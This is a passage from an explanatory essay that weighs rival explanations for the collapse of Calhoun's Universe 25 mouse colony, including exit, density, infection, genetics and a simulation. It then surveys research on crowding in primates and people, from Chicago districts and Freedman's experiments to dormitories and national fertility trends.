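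Calhoun argued that food, warmth and safety harmed the colony by keeping too many young alive in an enclosure they could not leave. He did not blame a lack of challenges, and the young males of Phase C faced more competition than wild mice usually do.

### A second pen, and mice moved to empty ones

Calhoun had two further pieces of evidence that the last generation could not breed. One came from a smaller colony he studied in parallel, in a pen with two cells instead of sixteen. His team killed these mice 300 days after their population passed from Phase C into Phase D and examined 148 females born in the last 50 days of Phase C. Their median age was 334 days, by which time a normal female would have had five or more litters.

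Eighty-two percent of these females had no placental scars, which pregnancy leaves in the uterus, so they had apparently never been pregnant. Only three were pregnant when they died, and each carried one embryo instead of the normal five or more.

This is the most precise measurement in *Death Squared*, and it shows that the failure to breed occurred in more than one pen. The main colony could not supply such data. According to *Does Mouse Utopia Exist?*, a skeptical review of Calhoun's mouse work, Calhoun held that removing mice for analysis would have disturbed that colony. But the smaller colony replicates only part of the result. Calhoun's team killed the mice, so no one knows whether it would have died out or recovered. The scars also do not show which sex had failed, since a healthy female among males that never court would have no scars either.

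During the middle third of Phase D, Calhoun's colleague Halsey Marsden moved small groups of mice from the crowded populations into new pens with plenty of room. Like the eight rats that Calhoun had spared from his indoor populations, the mice did not recover. According to Calhoun, every group almost completely failed to form a structured society or show the full range of reproductive behavior. Marsden also gave some of the mice opposite-sex partners that had grown up uncrowded, but this too produced very little adequate reproductive behavior.

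In 1970 Alsop saw mice that had survived crowded colonies and were now in uncrowded boxes. In one box six mice clung together as if the space frightened them, and in another a male attacked one female after another. Calhoun told him that none of the rats in three similar experiments had reproduced. In his Philadelphia lecture, Calhoun describes four male and four female rats, all in excellent physical condition, that he spared from an overcrowded population in a study of vitamin A. They did not conceive either, and he compared them to the beautiful ones.

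Marsden's transfers are the best evidence that the damage outlasted the crowding, but *Death Squared* does not give the number of groups, mice or litters. Some of the transferred females may also have been too old to breed. If Phase D lasted until the projected end, its middle third began around day 967, when the youngest mice in Universe 25 were already a year old, and ended well after the last females had reached menopause. Age would not explain why the mice failed to form groups, however, and the females in the two-cell pen were young enough to breed.

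Nor do the transfers rule out an infection or an inherited defect.

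## Other mouse colonies and rival explanations of the collapse

Nobody seems to have rebuilt Universe 25 and run it to the end. Two graduate theses come closest. Kessler finished his thesis two years before Calhoun's colony began, and Hammock finished his while Calhoun's colony was dying. Both gave mice ample food in closed quarters. Their colonies stopped growing, but none died out during the studies.

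### Kessler's and Hammock's colonies

Kessler followed two populations that grew freely and a control population, and he reported the results in *Interplay Between Social Ecology and Physiology, Genetics and Population Dynamics of Mice* (1966). He started with 16 pairs from four strains, whereas Calhoun later used four pairs from one strain. Kessler's mice ended up with less than three square inches each, compared with about 4.6 square inches of floor per mouse in Universe 25 at its peak population.

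Kessler's populations then held steady. Fewer females became pregnant and more newborns died, but the adults stayed in good general health and did not die faster. He saw abnormal sexual behavior, and crowded mice withdrew from one another. When he moved mice to roomier quarters, or connected their enclosure to others so they could leave, they behaved normally and bred.

Kessler set up his two crowded populations in the same way, yet they differed in reproduction, mortality and behavior at every density. A researcher who had run only one could not have known which of its features were typical.

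Hammock first ran a pilot study in 1969, with eight male and eight female Swiss Webster mice, and saw much of what Calhoun had described in rats. Pup deaths rose from 2 percent in the first round of litters to 71 percent in the second. Females stopped building nests, and groups of three to five males chased any female in heat. But no males became sleek and withdrawn like Calhoun's "beautiful ones". Instead, the whole population withdrew, and the mice cleaned only their faces, so their coats became matted.

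For the main experiment, Hammock divided 48 mice into three groups of ten females and six males. He put two groups in cages of about 16 by 20 inches and expected the first surviving litters to overcrowd them. He put the third in a cage with nine times the floor area, which he estimated could hold 197 mice.

The small cages never became overcrowded. In one, the females bore 130 pups in 77 days, and none lived more than three days, mostly because adults killed or ate them. The number of adults fell from 16 to 12. The colony in the large cage grew to 116 adults by day 136 and then weaned no more young, although the females kept giving birth. Both groups stabilised at nearly the same density, with about 24 square inches of floor per adult.

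In the other small cage, Hammock tested whether breeding could recover. On day 108 he cut the group from 14 adults to eight, and fighting soon stopped. The mice weaned 23 of 56 pups in the next round of births and 12 of 40 in the second. By then the cage held 43 animals with about 6.5 square inches each, and fighting had reached its highest level of the experiment. All 84 pups in the third round died. Hammock thought the group had overshot its limit because pups add little to crowding until they leave the nest.

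That recovery is good evidence that crowding can stop adult mice from raising young and that relieving it can let them start again. But the eight adults were founders that grew up elsewhere, so their recovery does not show whether mice raised in a crowd would recover.

Hammock's two studies also produced different results. He used the same strain and nearly the same procedure both times, but the pilot colony grew to about four times the number he considered comfortable. He thought the floor was essentially the only difference, with solid wood and litter in the pilot and wire mesh in the main experiment, but the sex ratio also differed. If a change of flooring or two extra females can determine whether a colony becomes overcrowded, the result of any one colony depends on details that most retellings leave out.

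Hammock's groups also don't show that a crowded colony would last. He stopped after six and a half months, and Universe 25 was still growing fast at that age. The females in his first small cage bore no pups in the last 91 days, so that group might well have died out if he had kept it going.

### House mice with and without a way out

In one of several studies of confined house mice that Hammock's review describes, Southwick (1955) gave the mice unlimited food and found that the population stopped growing mainly because adults ate or deserted the young. Survival averaged 59 percent in 129 litters attended only by females, but was between 19 and 31 percent in 107 litters with an adult male in the nest box. One male reduced survival as much as several did. Litters can therefore fail even without thousands of mice in a pen, if a mother cannot keep others out of her nest.

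Crowcroft and Rowe (1958) confined wild house mice until they stopped reproducing. When the researchers let some of the mice disperse, breeding resumed. They concluded that mice in nature would never reach such densities because animals would leave first. Evans (1949) found wild house mice living at extreme densities, with reduced breeding, but in places where the ways out had also become restricted.

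The lack of an exit from Universe 25 may therefore have contributed more to its collapse than the abundant food did. Mice that leave a colony reduce its density, free places for others and perhaps take infections with them, and these studies don't show which of these effects explains why an exit helps.

### Density alone

If lack of space alone makes mice deteriorate, any mice with equally little space should deteriorate too. Paigen, Currer and Svenson (2016), in *Effects of Varied Housing Density on a Hybrid Mouse Strain*, randomly assigned 336 newly weaned mice to 48 cages of 3, 5, 8 or 12 animals and followed them to the age of 20 months.

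Mortality did not depend on density. The highest rate was 22 percent, or four deaths, among females kept three to a cage. The researchers saw no fighting at any density. Three of 24 measures differed with density: males kept 12 to a cage had more fat, less lean tissue and a slightly faster heart rate. An earlier study from the same laboratory included a line of BALB/c mice, the strain Calhoun used. Females of that line had smaller adrenal glands at higher densities, whereas lasting stress usually enlarges them.

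In Paigen and colleagues' fullest cages, each mouse had 6.5 square inches of floor, about the same as Hammock's mice had when they fought most and lost all 84 pups. But Paigen and colleagues kept males and females apart, so no mouse had a mate to compete for or a litter to defend. Their mice also lived with at most 11 familiar companions in a room free of known mouse diseases. Adult mice can evidently live long and peacefully in very little space, which makes density alone a poor explanation of the collapse. Paigen and colleagues did not test what happens when hundreds of mice court and nurse in the same pen.

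The effects of crowding also depend on the strain of mouse. In *The Effects of Housing Density on Social Interactions* (2018), Lee, Obora and colleagues kept two strains at different densities. DBA/2 mice had more stress hormone in their blood when housed eight to a cage than two to a cage, but C57BL/6 mice did not. However, C57BL/6 mice from crowded cages avoided the side of a test chamber that held another mouse, while those from uncrowded cages preferred it. A drug that blocks serotonin production made crowded C57BL/6 mice more sociable and raised their stress hormones.

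Mice of that strain seem to cope with crowding by withdrawing. The beautiful ones were also withdrawn and, by Calhoun's account, unstressed, so they may have been coping similarly. Lee and colleagues did not test BALB/c mice and measured hormones in only eight animals per group. Still, strain differences could explain some of the disagreement among Calhoun, Hammock and Kessler.

Calhoun's best evidence that density alone did not cause the collapse was that mice from the crowded pens did not recover even when moved to empty ones. A direct test would keep the floor area and the number of mice fixed, and put partitions in half of the pens to vary how often the mice meet. If density alone causes the collapse, the partitions should make no difference.

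### Places in the group and control of space

Calhoun attributed the collapse to a shortage of social roles, which predicts that breeding will recover when roles open up. Breeding did recover when Hammock removed adults and when Crowcroft and Rowe let mice leave. But both changes also lowered the density, which could itself explain the recovery.

Removing territorial males would have the same flaw, unless the experimenter also removed the same number of withdrawn males from a second crowded pen. Calhoun would have strong support if breeding then recovered only in the pen with vacant territories. If it recovered equally in both pens, density would be the better explanation.

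Some later writers instead blame unequal control of space, arguing that a few aggressive males kept the best areas for themselves and crowded the other animals together. This happened in the 1962 rat rooms, where a male could guard the only ramp into an end pen. But Universe 25 had no end pens, and it had empty nest boxes even when its population peaked.

Dominant males may still have affected which mice bred. But if their control had caused the collapse, conditions should have improved as that control weakened, and Calhoun reports that they got worse. In Hammock's large cage, the mice living near the food drove between two and eight males to the far end and attacked them whenever they came out to eat. This arrangement broke down as the population grew, but the colony still stopped weaning young.

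Calhoun could have tested this explanation by comparing pens that had one narrow entrance to each nesting area, where a single male could shut out the rest, with pens that had several. If unequal control ruins a colony, only the colonies with single entrances should collapse.

### Infection

Calhoun acknowledged at the London meeting that his team had not been very sanitary. They removed most of the droppings and soiled bedding every six weeks to two months and never sterilised anything. He thought sterilising was unnecessary in a closed system, and pointed out that his mice survived better than those in most laboratory colonies.

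Good adult survival rules out a deadly epidemic among adults, but not an infection that makes mice sterile or kills their young. Healthy founders don't rule one out either, because keepers, food or bedding could have carried germs in later. Calhoun himself suggested that an infection might have caused about a dozen of his mice to run in circles.

The strongest evidence against infection comes from Calhoun's smaller colony, where most of the young females had apparently never been pregnant. A disease that killed fetuses or newborns could not explain that. An infection would have to prevent mating or conception, and suppress courtship in males while leaving their coats sleek and their appetites normal. Such an infection is possible, but it is a much more specific explanation than the claim that filth killed the colony.

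Calhoun could have tested whether an infection caused the collapse by putting a few withdrawn mice into a healthy, uncrowded colony. If it did, the healthy mice should have begun to decline too. He could also have run a second crowded pen under sterile conditions. A collapse there would have shown that infection was not necessary to produce one.

### Inbreeding and new mutations

Inbreeding is an unlikely explanation for the collapse, although a colony with eight founders soon consists of relatives, and in many species the offspring of relatives are less fertile. The mice were BALB/c, a strain that breeders had already inbred for so many generations that its members were nearly identical genetically. A few more generations could hardly have made them more inbred, and such mice normally breed well enough to keep a laboratory supplied.

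Genetic uniformity could still have mattered, because if BALB/c mice cope badly with crowds, nearly every mouse in the pen would have had the same weakness. Kessler's mice came from four strains, and coat color proportions changed in the same direction in both of his crowded populations, which suggests that some inherited types left more young than others. Calhoun thought Kessler's colonies had become so dense because they had more founders. He later varied the number of founders in his own colonies and found little effect. Varying the number of strains would be more informative, because extra founders from one inbred strain add almost no genetic variety.

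A more ambitious genetic explanation is that harmful mutations built up because mice that would have died in the wild survived in the easy conditions of the pen. Woodley of Menie, Sarraf and colleagues published this explanation in 2017 in *Social Epistasis Amplifies the Fitness Costs of Deleterious Mutations*, and they also apply it to falling human birth rates. "Social epistasis" is their term for interactions between the genes of different animals. A mouse with a mutation that disturbs its behavior could harm neighbors that lack the mutation, for instance by invading their nests or disrupting their courtship, so a few carriers might damage a whole group. The researchers present Universe 25 as a possible case of this and as an opportunity to test their model.

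The main difficulty is time. Only 496 days passed between the first litters and the last pup to survive. A female mouse takes about six weeks to mature and three more to carry a litter, so there was room for about eight generations at most. Suppose that new mutations reduced breeding success by a fraction $s$ in each generation. After $t$ generations the remaining success would be

$$(1-s)^t$$

For success to fall to a tenth of its original level in eight generations, $s$ would have to be about 25 percent. Experiments on mice give no reason to expect a value near that. Chebib, Jonas and colleagues (2024), in *An estimate of fitness reduction from mutation accumulation in a mammal*, bred small lines of mice with natural selection largely removed, the first replicated experiment of this kind in a vertebrate. Dumont (2024), in *Little impact of new mutations on mammalian trait variation*, summarises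 their result as only weak effects on some traits.

Even if weak effects on carriers can become strong effects on a group, as Woodley of Menie and colleagues could answer, a new mutation starts in a single animal. It would have had to spread widely in a few generations while harming the mice that carried it. Natural selection also still acted in the pen, since mothers that neglected their young left fewer descendants. A harmful gene that one of the founders already carried is a more plausible cause, because it could have reached many mice within two or three generations. The collapse would then be due to the chance ancestry of one colony, and a colony with other founders might avoid it.

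Calhoun acknowledged in London that some mutation had probably occurred, but he argued, without testing it, that the last generation must have been genetically very much like the first.

### Mice that recovered and mice that did not

Kessler's mice bred after he moved them, but most of Marsden's did not. Christian and Lemunyan (1958), whom Hammock also reviews, had a result in between. None of their females appeared pregnant while crowded, and almost half never bore a litter even after the researchers separated them.

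When the mice were removed from the crowd may explain much of the difference. Marsden took his from declining populations in which mothering had already broken down. Kessler's populations were stable, so at least some mothers were still raising young. On Calhoun's theory, mice should recover only if they had received normal care. Both results fit that theory, but an infection in Marsden's mice or a hardier mixture of strains in Kessler's would also fit them.

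Damage from crowding can pass from one generation to the next without any genetic change. Christian and Lemunyan found stunted growth in the descendants of crowded mice and attributed it to mothers that produced too little milk or poor milk. A poorly nourished daughter may become a poor mother herself and pass the damage on.

Swapping newborn pups between mothers can separate these possibilities. An experimenter would give pups from the colony to healthy mothers outside, give healthy pups to mothers in the colony, and later move every surviving pup to a roomy pen to see whether it bred. Moving adults would not work, because an adult takes its genes, its infections and its upbringing along.

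| Cause of the failure | Colony pups raised by healthy mothers | Healthy pups raised in the colony |
|---|---|---|
| Crowding, but only while it lasts | Breed | Breed |
| A bad upbringing | Breed | Fail |
| An inherited defect | Fail | Breed |
| A lasting infection | Fail if infected before the move, and may infect others | Fail |

Calhoun never exchanged pups between mothers in Universe 25 and mothers outside it. He had time to, because females went on conceiving for more than 300 days after the last surviving pup was born. Having colony mothers raise outside pups would have been hard, since they were losing their own young. But having outside mothers raise colony pups would have been enough to distinguish a bad upbringing from an inherited defect.

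### A simulation fitted to one colony

*The Calhoun Experiment Study by Means of Agent-Based Modeling* describes an attempt by the physicists Gwizdałła and Duś to reproduce Universe 25 in a computer simulation that runs in steps of one day. Researchers can rerun a simulated colony thousands of times, which no laboratory could afford to do with live mice.

For the growth phase, they chose a lifespan curve, a delay before the first matings, a litter size, a sex ratio and a daily chance that a female becomes pregnant. They ran each combination 100 times. Few runs matched Calhoun's counts. Some simulated colonies died out during this phase even though the model did not yet include any harm from crowding, so chance alone can end a colony with eight founders.

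Very different settings also fitted about equally well. In one good combination, litters almost always had about ten pups. In another, litters also averaged ten pups but varied greatly in size, and females were twice as likely to become pregnant on a given day. The population counts alone were not enough to tell which was closer to the real mice.

To produce the decline, Gwizdałła and Duś added two thresholds of population size. Above one of them, mothers abandon litters with a fixed probability and a fixed share of males permanently become beautiful ones. Above the other, every mouse becomes less able to breed. Each mouse starts with a score $d$ of 1. When the population $N$ exceeds the threshold $N_c$, the model changes the score to

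$$d_{\text{new}} = d_{\text{old}} \times \frac{N_c}{N}$$

With a threshold of 350, for example, a population of 700 would halve every score. A male's score is the probability that he fathers a litter when the model selects him, and a lower score gives a female smaller litters. Scores never rise again, and each pup starts with the average of its parents' scores. Thresholds of 300 to 400 mice gave the best results. In some of those runs, the population rose and fell roughly as Universe 25's did up to day 800, where the comparison stops.

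Density causes the collapse in the model because its programmers made density the trigger. Under the rule for newborn pups, the score that passes from parents to young could represent a bad upbringing, a chronic infection or a harmful gene, and the population curve would look the same in each case. Gwizdałła and Duś accept that other mechanisms could explain the changes, and they decline to say whether overcrowding or prosperity was to blame.

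More computing cannot fix this, because the model has about ten adjustable settings and only one colony's counts to match. Any lasting suppression of breeding that begins at about the right time will produce a curve of roughly the right shape. The model could be tested on results not used to tune it. A simulated mouse's scores never recover, so it would stay impaired after moving to an empty pen. This matches what happened to Marsden's mice but not to Kessler's.

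Counts from more colonies would also show how much real populations vary. Calhoun had presumably set up two dozen colonies before Universe 25, given its number, but he published little about most of them. Without those records, nobody can say how often his crowded colonies levelled off or declined, or whether Universe 25 was typical.

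## Crowding in monkeys, apes and people

Calhoun believed that crowding would disturb any social animal, so monkeys, apes and humans with too little room should show the same troubles as his rodents. From the 1960s on, researchers looked for those troubles in zoos, city districts, laboratories and college dormitories. They mostly measured aggression, stress and task performance, and none tested whether a crowded population would die out.

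### Aggression and coping in primates

After Calhoun's 1962 article, many researchers expected animals to fight more as their space shrank, because they would meet more often. This idea became known as the density-aggression model. *Social network changes during space restriction in zoo chimpanzees* (Koyama and Aureli, 2018) lists studies that supported it in dwarf mongooses, rabbits, baboons and pigtailed macaques.

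The primatologist Frans de Waal proposed a rival, the *coping model*, in which primates respond to the higher risk of conflict by acting to reduce it. He drew much of the inspiration for it from a chimpanzee colony at Arnhem Zoo in the Netherlands, which spent each winter in a hall with about a twentieth of its summer space. Nieuwenhuijsen and de Waal (1982) found that aggression was about 1.7 times as frequent in the hall, a small increase for such a large loss of space. Grooming and submissive greetings also became more frequent.

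Koyama and Aureli describe three coping strategies:

- **Tension reduction.** The animals groom and appease one another more, which makes a quarrel less likely to escalate.
- **Conflict avoidance.** They seek out fewer companions. Friendly contact declines and mild threats may increase, but severe aggression does not.
- **Inhibition.** They fight less, and also groom and submit less.

Grooming can rise or fall under this model, so a change in grooming is weak evidence for it. A large and lasting rise in serious fighting would be evidence against it.

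Koyama and Aureli analysed observations made in 2000 of a group of 29 chimpanzees at Chester Zoo in England. For six weeks the chimpanzees could move between a 143-square-meter hall and a 2,000-square-meter outdoor enclosure. For the next five weeks they had to stay in the hall, which gave them about five square meters of floor each.

The adults did not become more aggressive during the restriction, averaging 0.14 aggressive incidents an hour compared with 0.17 before it. But they groomed fewer partners, 7.4 on average instead of 9.7, and the females mostly dropped the partners they had groomed least. The alpha male, however, went from five partners to ten. Koyama and Aureli interpret the overall pattern as conflict avoidance.

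The restriction was milder than the floor areas suggest, because the weather was cold and the males had been spending only about 15 percent of their time outdoors anyway. The chimpanzees mainly lost a way to get away from one another, which the mice in Universe 25 also lacked. They did not fight more during the five weeks indoors, but the hall was 12 meters high and had a climbing frame, so a chimpanzee could still climb away from a quarrel.

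A group of zoo orangutans fought more when they had less room. *Conflict resolution in socially housed Sumatran orangutans (Pongo abelii)* (Kopp and Liebal, 2018) reports 114 aggressive interactions in 157.5 hours of video of six orangutans at Dortmund Zoo in Germany. Both open conflict and peaceful conflict resolution were more common in the small winter quarters than in the large summer enclosure. Wild orangutans spend much of their time alone and usually deal with conflict by leaving. The zoo also divided the group in two for the winter, so the smaller space may not fully explain the difference.

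Animals that don't fight may still be under stress. In addition to crowded mice, Lee and colleagues studied 31 rhesus macaques in four groups and 31 Japanese macaques in five. The groups had 1.6 to 3.6 square meters per animal. They observed each group for ten days and found no relation between density and aggression in either species. Yet the most crowded rhesus macaques had more of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood than those with 2.9 square meters each. Among the Japanese macaques, friendly contact declined as density rose, and the most crowded animals had lower cortisol than the most crowded rhesus macaques.

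The rhesus macaques' hormone levels suggested that crowding affected them, which a count of fights alone would not have shown. But the hormone result depends on very few groups, and one group with an unusually harsh dominant animal could have produced it.

The coping model is a good reason to doubt that less space always makes primates violent. It is much less relevant to Universe 25, where the lasting failure was in courtship and the care of young. Mice born into the crowd had no earlier social life to go back to, unlike chimpanzees that avoid most of their companions for five weeks and can rejoin them in spring.

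### Crowded homes in Chicago

In *Population Density and Pathology* (1972), Galle, Gove and McPherson used figures from around 1960 to look for human versions of Calhoun's results in 75 districts of Chicago. They chose five outcomes to correspond to what he had seen in his rats.

| Trouble among the rats | Measure in Chicago |
|---|---|
| Early death | Death rate, adjusted for age |
| Failure to reproduce | Births relative to the number of women of childbearing age |
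| Neglect of young | Public assistance to people under 18 |
| Aggression | Juvenile delinquency |
| Withdrawal and other disturbed behavior | Admissions to mental hospitals |

Some of these matches are poor. A family on public assistance is short of money, which is weak evidence of how well the parents look after their children.

Galle and colleagues began with the number of people per acre. Districts with more people per acre tended to have worse outcomes, but the relation almost disappeared once they adjusted for social class and ethnicity. They then split density into four parts:

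$$\frac{\text{people}}{\text{acre}} = \frac{\text{people}}{\text{room}} \times \frac{\text{rooms}}{\text{dwelling}} \times \frac{\text{dwellings}}{\text{building}} \times \frac{\text{buildings}}{\text{acre}}$$

Two districts can have the same number of people per acre but differ greatly in how crowded their homes are. Suppose one has 5 apartment buildings per acre, each with 20 four-room apartments, and two people in every apartment. Another has 10 smaller buildings per acre, each with 5 two-room apartments, and four people in every apartment. Both have 200 people per acre, but there are two rooms per person in the first district and only half a room per person in the second.

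Together, the four parts were still related to the outcomes after the adjustments for class and ethnicity. People per room mattered most for deaths, births, public assistance and delinquency. Admissions to mental hospitals were more closely related to the number of rooms per dwelling, perhaps because many people in very small dwellings lived alone. If so, the problem there could have been isolation rather than crowding.

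The result for births was also the opposite of Calhoun's. *Crowding and Human Reproduction*, a later article, points out that Galle and colleagues found higher fertility in crowded areas. The births may have caused the crowding, since a couple that has three children in a two-room apartment raises the number of people per room.

Class is the hardest factor to adjust for, because poor families can afford fewer rooms. If a researcher measures class crudely, some of the harm done by poverty will look like harm done by crowding. But if poverty hurts people partly by crowding them, adjusting for class also removes some of crowding's real effect. In *Methodological considerations in the study of population density and social pathology*, Ward repeated the analysis with different measures of class and ethnicity and got results that differed in several significant ways. The figures are also for whole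 districts, so they can't show whether the people in the crowded apartments were the ones who fell ill or broke the law.

Gove, Hughes and Galle (1979) tried to avoid both problems by interviewing about 2,000 people in parts of Chicago where crowding and class were less closely linked. People with less room at home reported poorer mental health and worse family relations. In other surveys, according to Ramsden and Adams, some researchers found more trouble in denser places, some found less, and some found no relation.

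### Freedman's experiments

Experiments can separate crowding from poverty because the experimenter decides who gets crowded. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who was worried about population growth, encouraged the psychologist Jonathan Freedman to run the first laboratory experiments on human crowding, at Stanford University in the late 1960s.

Freedman, Klevansky and Ehrlich (1971) put groups of the same size into rooms of about 35 to 160 square feet for sessions of about four hours. Nine people in the smallest room had roughly four square feet each, enough for little more than a chair. Participants did simple tasks, such as crossing out digits, and harder ones, such as memorising words and thinking of unusual uses for objects. Those in the small rooms performed as well as those in the large ones.

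In further experiments, Freedman and his colleagues (1972) had some groups play a game in which players could cooperate or compete, and had others listen to court cases and choose sentences. Men were more competitive and chose harsher sentences in small rooms than in large ones, while women were less competitive and more lenient in small rooms. Room size made no difference in mixed groups.

Freedman concluded in *Crowding and Behavior* (1975) that density had no general bad effect on people. He suggested that density intensifies whatever they already feel, so a packed room would make a good party better and a tense meeting worse. Ramsden writes in *From Rodent Utopia to Urban Hell* that Freedman's work led many to argue that people could cope with densities that harmed lower animals.

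Other experimenters did find harm. Paulus, in *Density does affect task performance*, reports three experiments with 236 undergraduates. Larger groups and shorter distances between people made performance worse, and smaller rooms did so only for the men. Evans (1975), in *Behavioral and physiological consequences of crowding in humans*, found that people in a crowded room had higher blood pressure and faster heart rates than people in an uncrowded one. They also made more errors when signals came quickly or when they had to do two tasks at once, cooperated less well, and were less tolerant of frustration afterwards.

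Evans thought that crowding raises arousal, which disrupts complex work more than simple work. That could explain part of the disagreement with Freedman, though some of Freedman's tasks were not simple. Another possible explanation is that people can keep up their performance for a few hours by trying harder, and that the strain shows in their blood pressure or in what they do later.

The experiments isolate the effect of a small room much better than the Chicago study does, but they reproduce Calhoun's conditions less well because the subjects were volunteers who knew they would go home. They didn't have to sleep in the room, defend a place in it or raise children there. A student who can work elbow to elbow with eight others for an afternoon might still be miserable after living with them for a year.

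### Density without crowding

Results like Freedman's made it hard to keep treating density and crowding as the same thing. Stokols (1972), in *A Social-Psychological Model of Human Crowding Phenomena*, argued for separating the two and described crowding as the stress people feel when they want more space than they have. In Stokols's view, limited space is necessary for crowding but not enough to cause it. A passenger might feel comfortable in a car with four friends but crowded on a bus with ten strangers, although the car is denser. Walden and Forsyth, in *Close Encounters of the Stressful Kind*, explain that researchers looked for new definitions partly because density did not reliably produce bad effects.

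Researchers can also raise density in two ways, by shrinking the room or by adding people. Freedman shrank the room and kept the group the same size. In Universe 25 the pen stayed the same size and the number of mice grew, so each mouse had more strangers to deal with as well as less floor. Stokols found a similar division among the human studies. Researchers who compared larger groups with smaller ones, on psychiatric wards, on playgrounds and in experiments, generally reported more aggressive and less sociable behavior in the larger groups. Freedman's results are therefore weak evidence against Calhoun, who was mainly concerned with how often animals had to deal with one another.

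The psychologist Andrew Baum studied crowding in college dormitories, where students live for months and cannot easily move out. According to Ramsden, Baum thought Freedman had failed to study conditions like those of Calhoun's rats. Baum and Valins (1977) compared two dormitory designs that gave each student a similar amount of space. In one, more than 30 students shared a long corridor, a bathroom and a lounge. In the other, four to six students shared a suite with its own bathroom and lounge.

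Students had similar amounts of floor space whichever design they lived in, but the corridor students felt more crowded and complained more about meeting people when they didn't want to. When they had to wait with a stranger in a laboratory, they also sat farther away and looked at the stranger less. This resembles a much milder form of the withdrawal that Calhoun described.

Baum and Davis (1980) then tested whether changing a building would make the problem go away. They turned a few bedrooms in the middle of a long corridor into lounges, which split a floor of about 40 students into two groups of about 20. Students on that floor felt less crowded, made more friends and felt more in control of their social lives than students on a similar, unchanged floor. The conversion removed some bedrooms, so the comparison wasn't perfectly clean, but extra space doesn't easily explain the improvement.

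These dormitory studies support Calhoun's theory, which was about unwanted contact, better than they support the usual summary of it. They suggest that a building's design can make the same number of people more or less of a burden to one another, much as Calhoun's ramps and added rooms did for rodents. Calhoun also extended his limit of twelve per group from rats to people, but Baum's results give no particular support to that number.

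### Control, privacy and a way out

A private room helps because its occupant can decide when to see other people. The psychologists Cohen and Sherrod argued that lacking this kind of control explained many effects that others had attributed to density. In their analysis of housing data, density seemed to harm only people who lacked control over their surroundings.

Sherrod (1974) had already tested this in a laboratory. He told some of the people working in a packed room that they could move to a roomier one if they wanted to. Afterwards, they kept trying to solve frustrating puzzles for longer than equally crowded people who weren't given that choice. Just knowing they could leave seems to have reduced the after-effects of crowding.

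Mitchell (1971) found a similar pattern in Hong Kong. Very crowded housing had little effect on serious emotional strain, but sharing a dwelling with unrelated people did cause stress, especially on upper floors. Families near the ground can get away from the people they share a kitchen with more easily than families on the tenth floor, because they can send the children out to play or sit in the street after a quarrel.

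People who cannot leave at all do worse, though crowding alone can rarely be blamed. Evans describes a historical review by Biderman, Louria and Bacchus (1963) of slave ships, prisons and concentration camps. They concluded that deaths were especially high where captors didn't care what happened to the people they held, and where epidemics spread. The captives also suffered hunger, filth and terror, so these cases can't show how much harm crowding did by itself.

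Modern institutions are less extreme. Xie, Dai and Yang (2025), in *The Influence of Perceived Crowdedness on Aggressive Behavior*, review a prison study that linked both personal space and population density to the number and rate of rule violations. They also describe a psychiatric ward where aggression became more likely as the number of patients rose. But an overcrowded prison may also have too few guards and too little for prisoners to do, and either could lead to more violations.

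The human evidence about boredom and lacking a useful place in the group is closer to Calhoun's own explanation, which was about social roles. Stokols describes research by the psychologist Roger Barker comparing schools that had few students for the available activities with schools that had many. Students in small schools tended to get satisfaction from taking on challenges and being good at things, while students in large schools more often got it from watching others take part. A school of 100 and a school of 2,000 each need one goalkeeper for the first team, so a much smaller share of students at the larger school can have the position.

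Barker's result does not depend on floor space per student. The large school could have spacious buildings and still leave most of its students as spectators. It could also create more roles by starting a second team, a newspaper or an orchestra, which mice in a pen cannot do. Ramsden and Adams explain that Calhoun thought humanity had responded to population pressure in a similar way, by inventing new social roles and technologies, and that this "conceptual space" could make up for lost physical space.

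### The best human evidence for Calhoun

Calhoun's own human example, the Ik of Uganda, was a poor one. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull had described the Ik as extraordinarily cruel, even to children. Calhoun compared them to his mice and blamed their cruelty on their move from small hunting bands into larger permanent villages. One critic replied that the Ik were hardly crowded on their mountain and had instead lost their culture and sense of worth. The Ik had also lost their hunting grounds and were short of food, so density is one of the less likely explanations.

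His general position was stronger. The biologist Charles Southwick, who had studied confined house mice in the 1950s, reviewed the research on animals and people in *The Biology and Psychology of Crowding in Man and Animals* (Southwick, 1971). He agreed that crowding could do real damage, and added that animals often need some crowding to breed and to organise their groups normally. On this view, harm begins above an optimal level of crowding. A study that compares two densities below that level would find no harm, and Freedman's volunteers may not have been in the room long enough to exceed it.

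Xie and colleagues recently surveyed 848 adults in China, who rated how crowded their neighborhoods felt and answered questions about their own anger, hostility and aggression. People who felt more crowded reported more aggression. The correlation was 0.46, so differences in perceived crowding could statistically account for about a fifth (0.46 squared, or 0.21) of the differences in reported aggression.

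Relative deprivation, the feeling of being worse off than one ought to be compared with others, accounted for about 22 percent of the association. Crowding was more closely related to this feeling among people who often compared themselves with those doing better. A family in a small apartment may therefore resent its situation more if it often compares its home with larger ones.

The survey does not show that crowding made anyone aggressive. Xie and colleagues asked all the questions at one time, so hostile people may have been more likely to call their neighborhoods crowded. Someone having a bad week might also have given gloomier answers to every question. The average crowding score was only 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, so few respondents can have felt very crowded.

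Xie and colleagues did not measure how many people lived in each home or district either. They describe an earlier housing study in which aggression inside and outside the family was related to feeling crowded but had little relation to actual density. This supports Calhoun's emphasis on unwanted contact, but it also suggests that the number of people per acre is a poor predictor of violence.

Fertility is the most important outcome to compare with Universe 25. *Increasing Population Densities Predict Decreasing Fertility Rates Over Time* (Rotella et al., 2021) compared 174 countries from 1950 to 2019. Denser countries tended to have lower fertility, and fertility tended to fall within a country as its density rose. This relation held after adjustment for economic, geographic and other factors, including the position of women. It was weaker in countries with harsher living conditions, stronger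 religious belief or stricter social norms.

This is the strongest human result in Calhoun's favor, because it covers most of the world and follows countries over time. But it doesn't come from an experiment. Over those seven decades most countries gained people, schools, cities and contraceptives while their birth rates fell, and statistical adjustments can't reliably separate the effects of changes that happened so closely together. National density is also a crude measure of how closely people live. Egypt's average includes a lot of empty desert, while nearly all Egyptians live along the Nile.

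The result also fits poorly with that of Galle and colleagues, who found more births in Chicago's crowded districts. Both results could be right, because high land prices in a dense country might lead couples to have fewer children, while within one city the families with the most children have the least room per person.

Rotella and colleagues drew on *life history theory*, a branch of evolutionary biology about how organisms divide their effort between growing, reproducing and caring for young. According to this theory, parents in a dense, competitive place may do better to have fewer children and invest more in each. For example, a couple might stop at one child to pay for a good school.

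That decline would be very different from the one Calhoun recorded. Late in Universe 25, females still conceived but lost all their young. In most of the countries that Rotella and colleagues studied, women had fewer children, and a larger share of them survived to adulthood.

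## How retellings changed the findings

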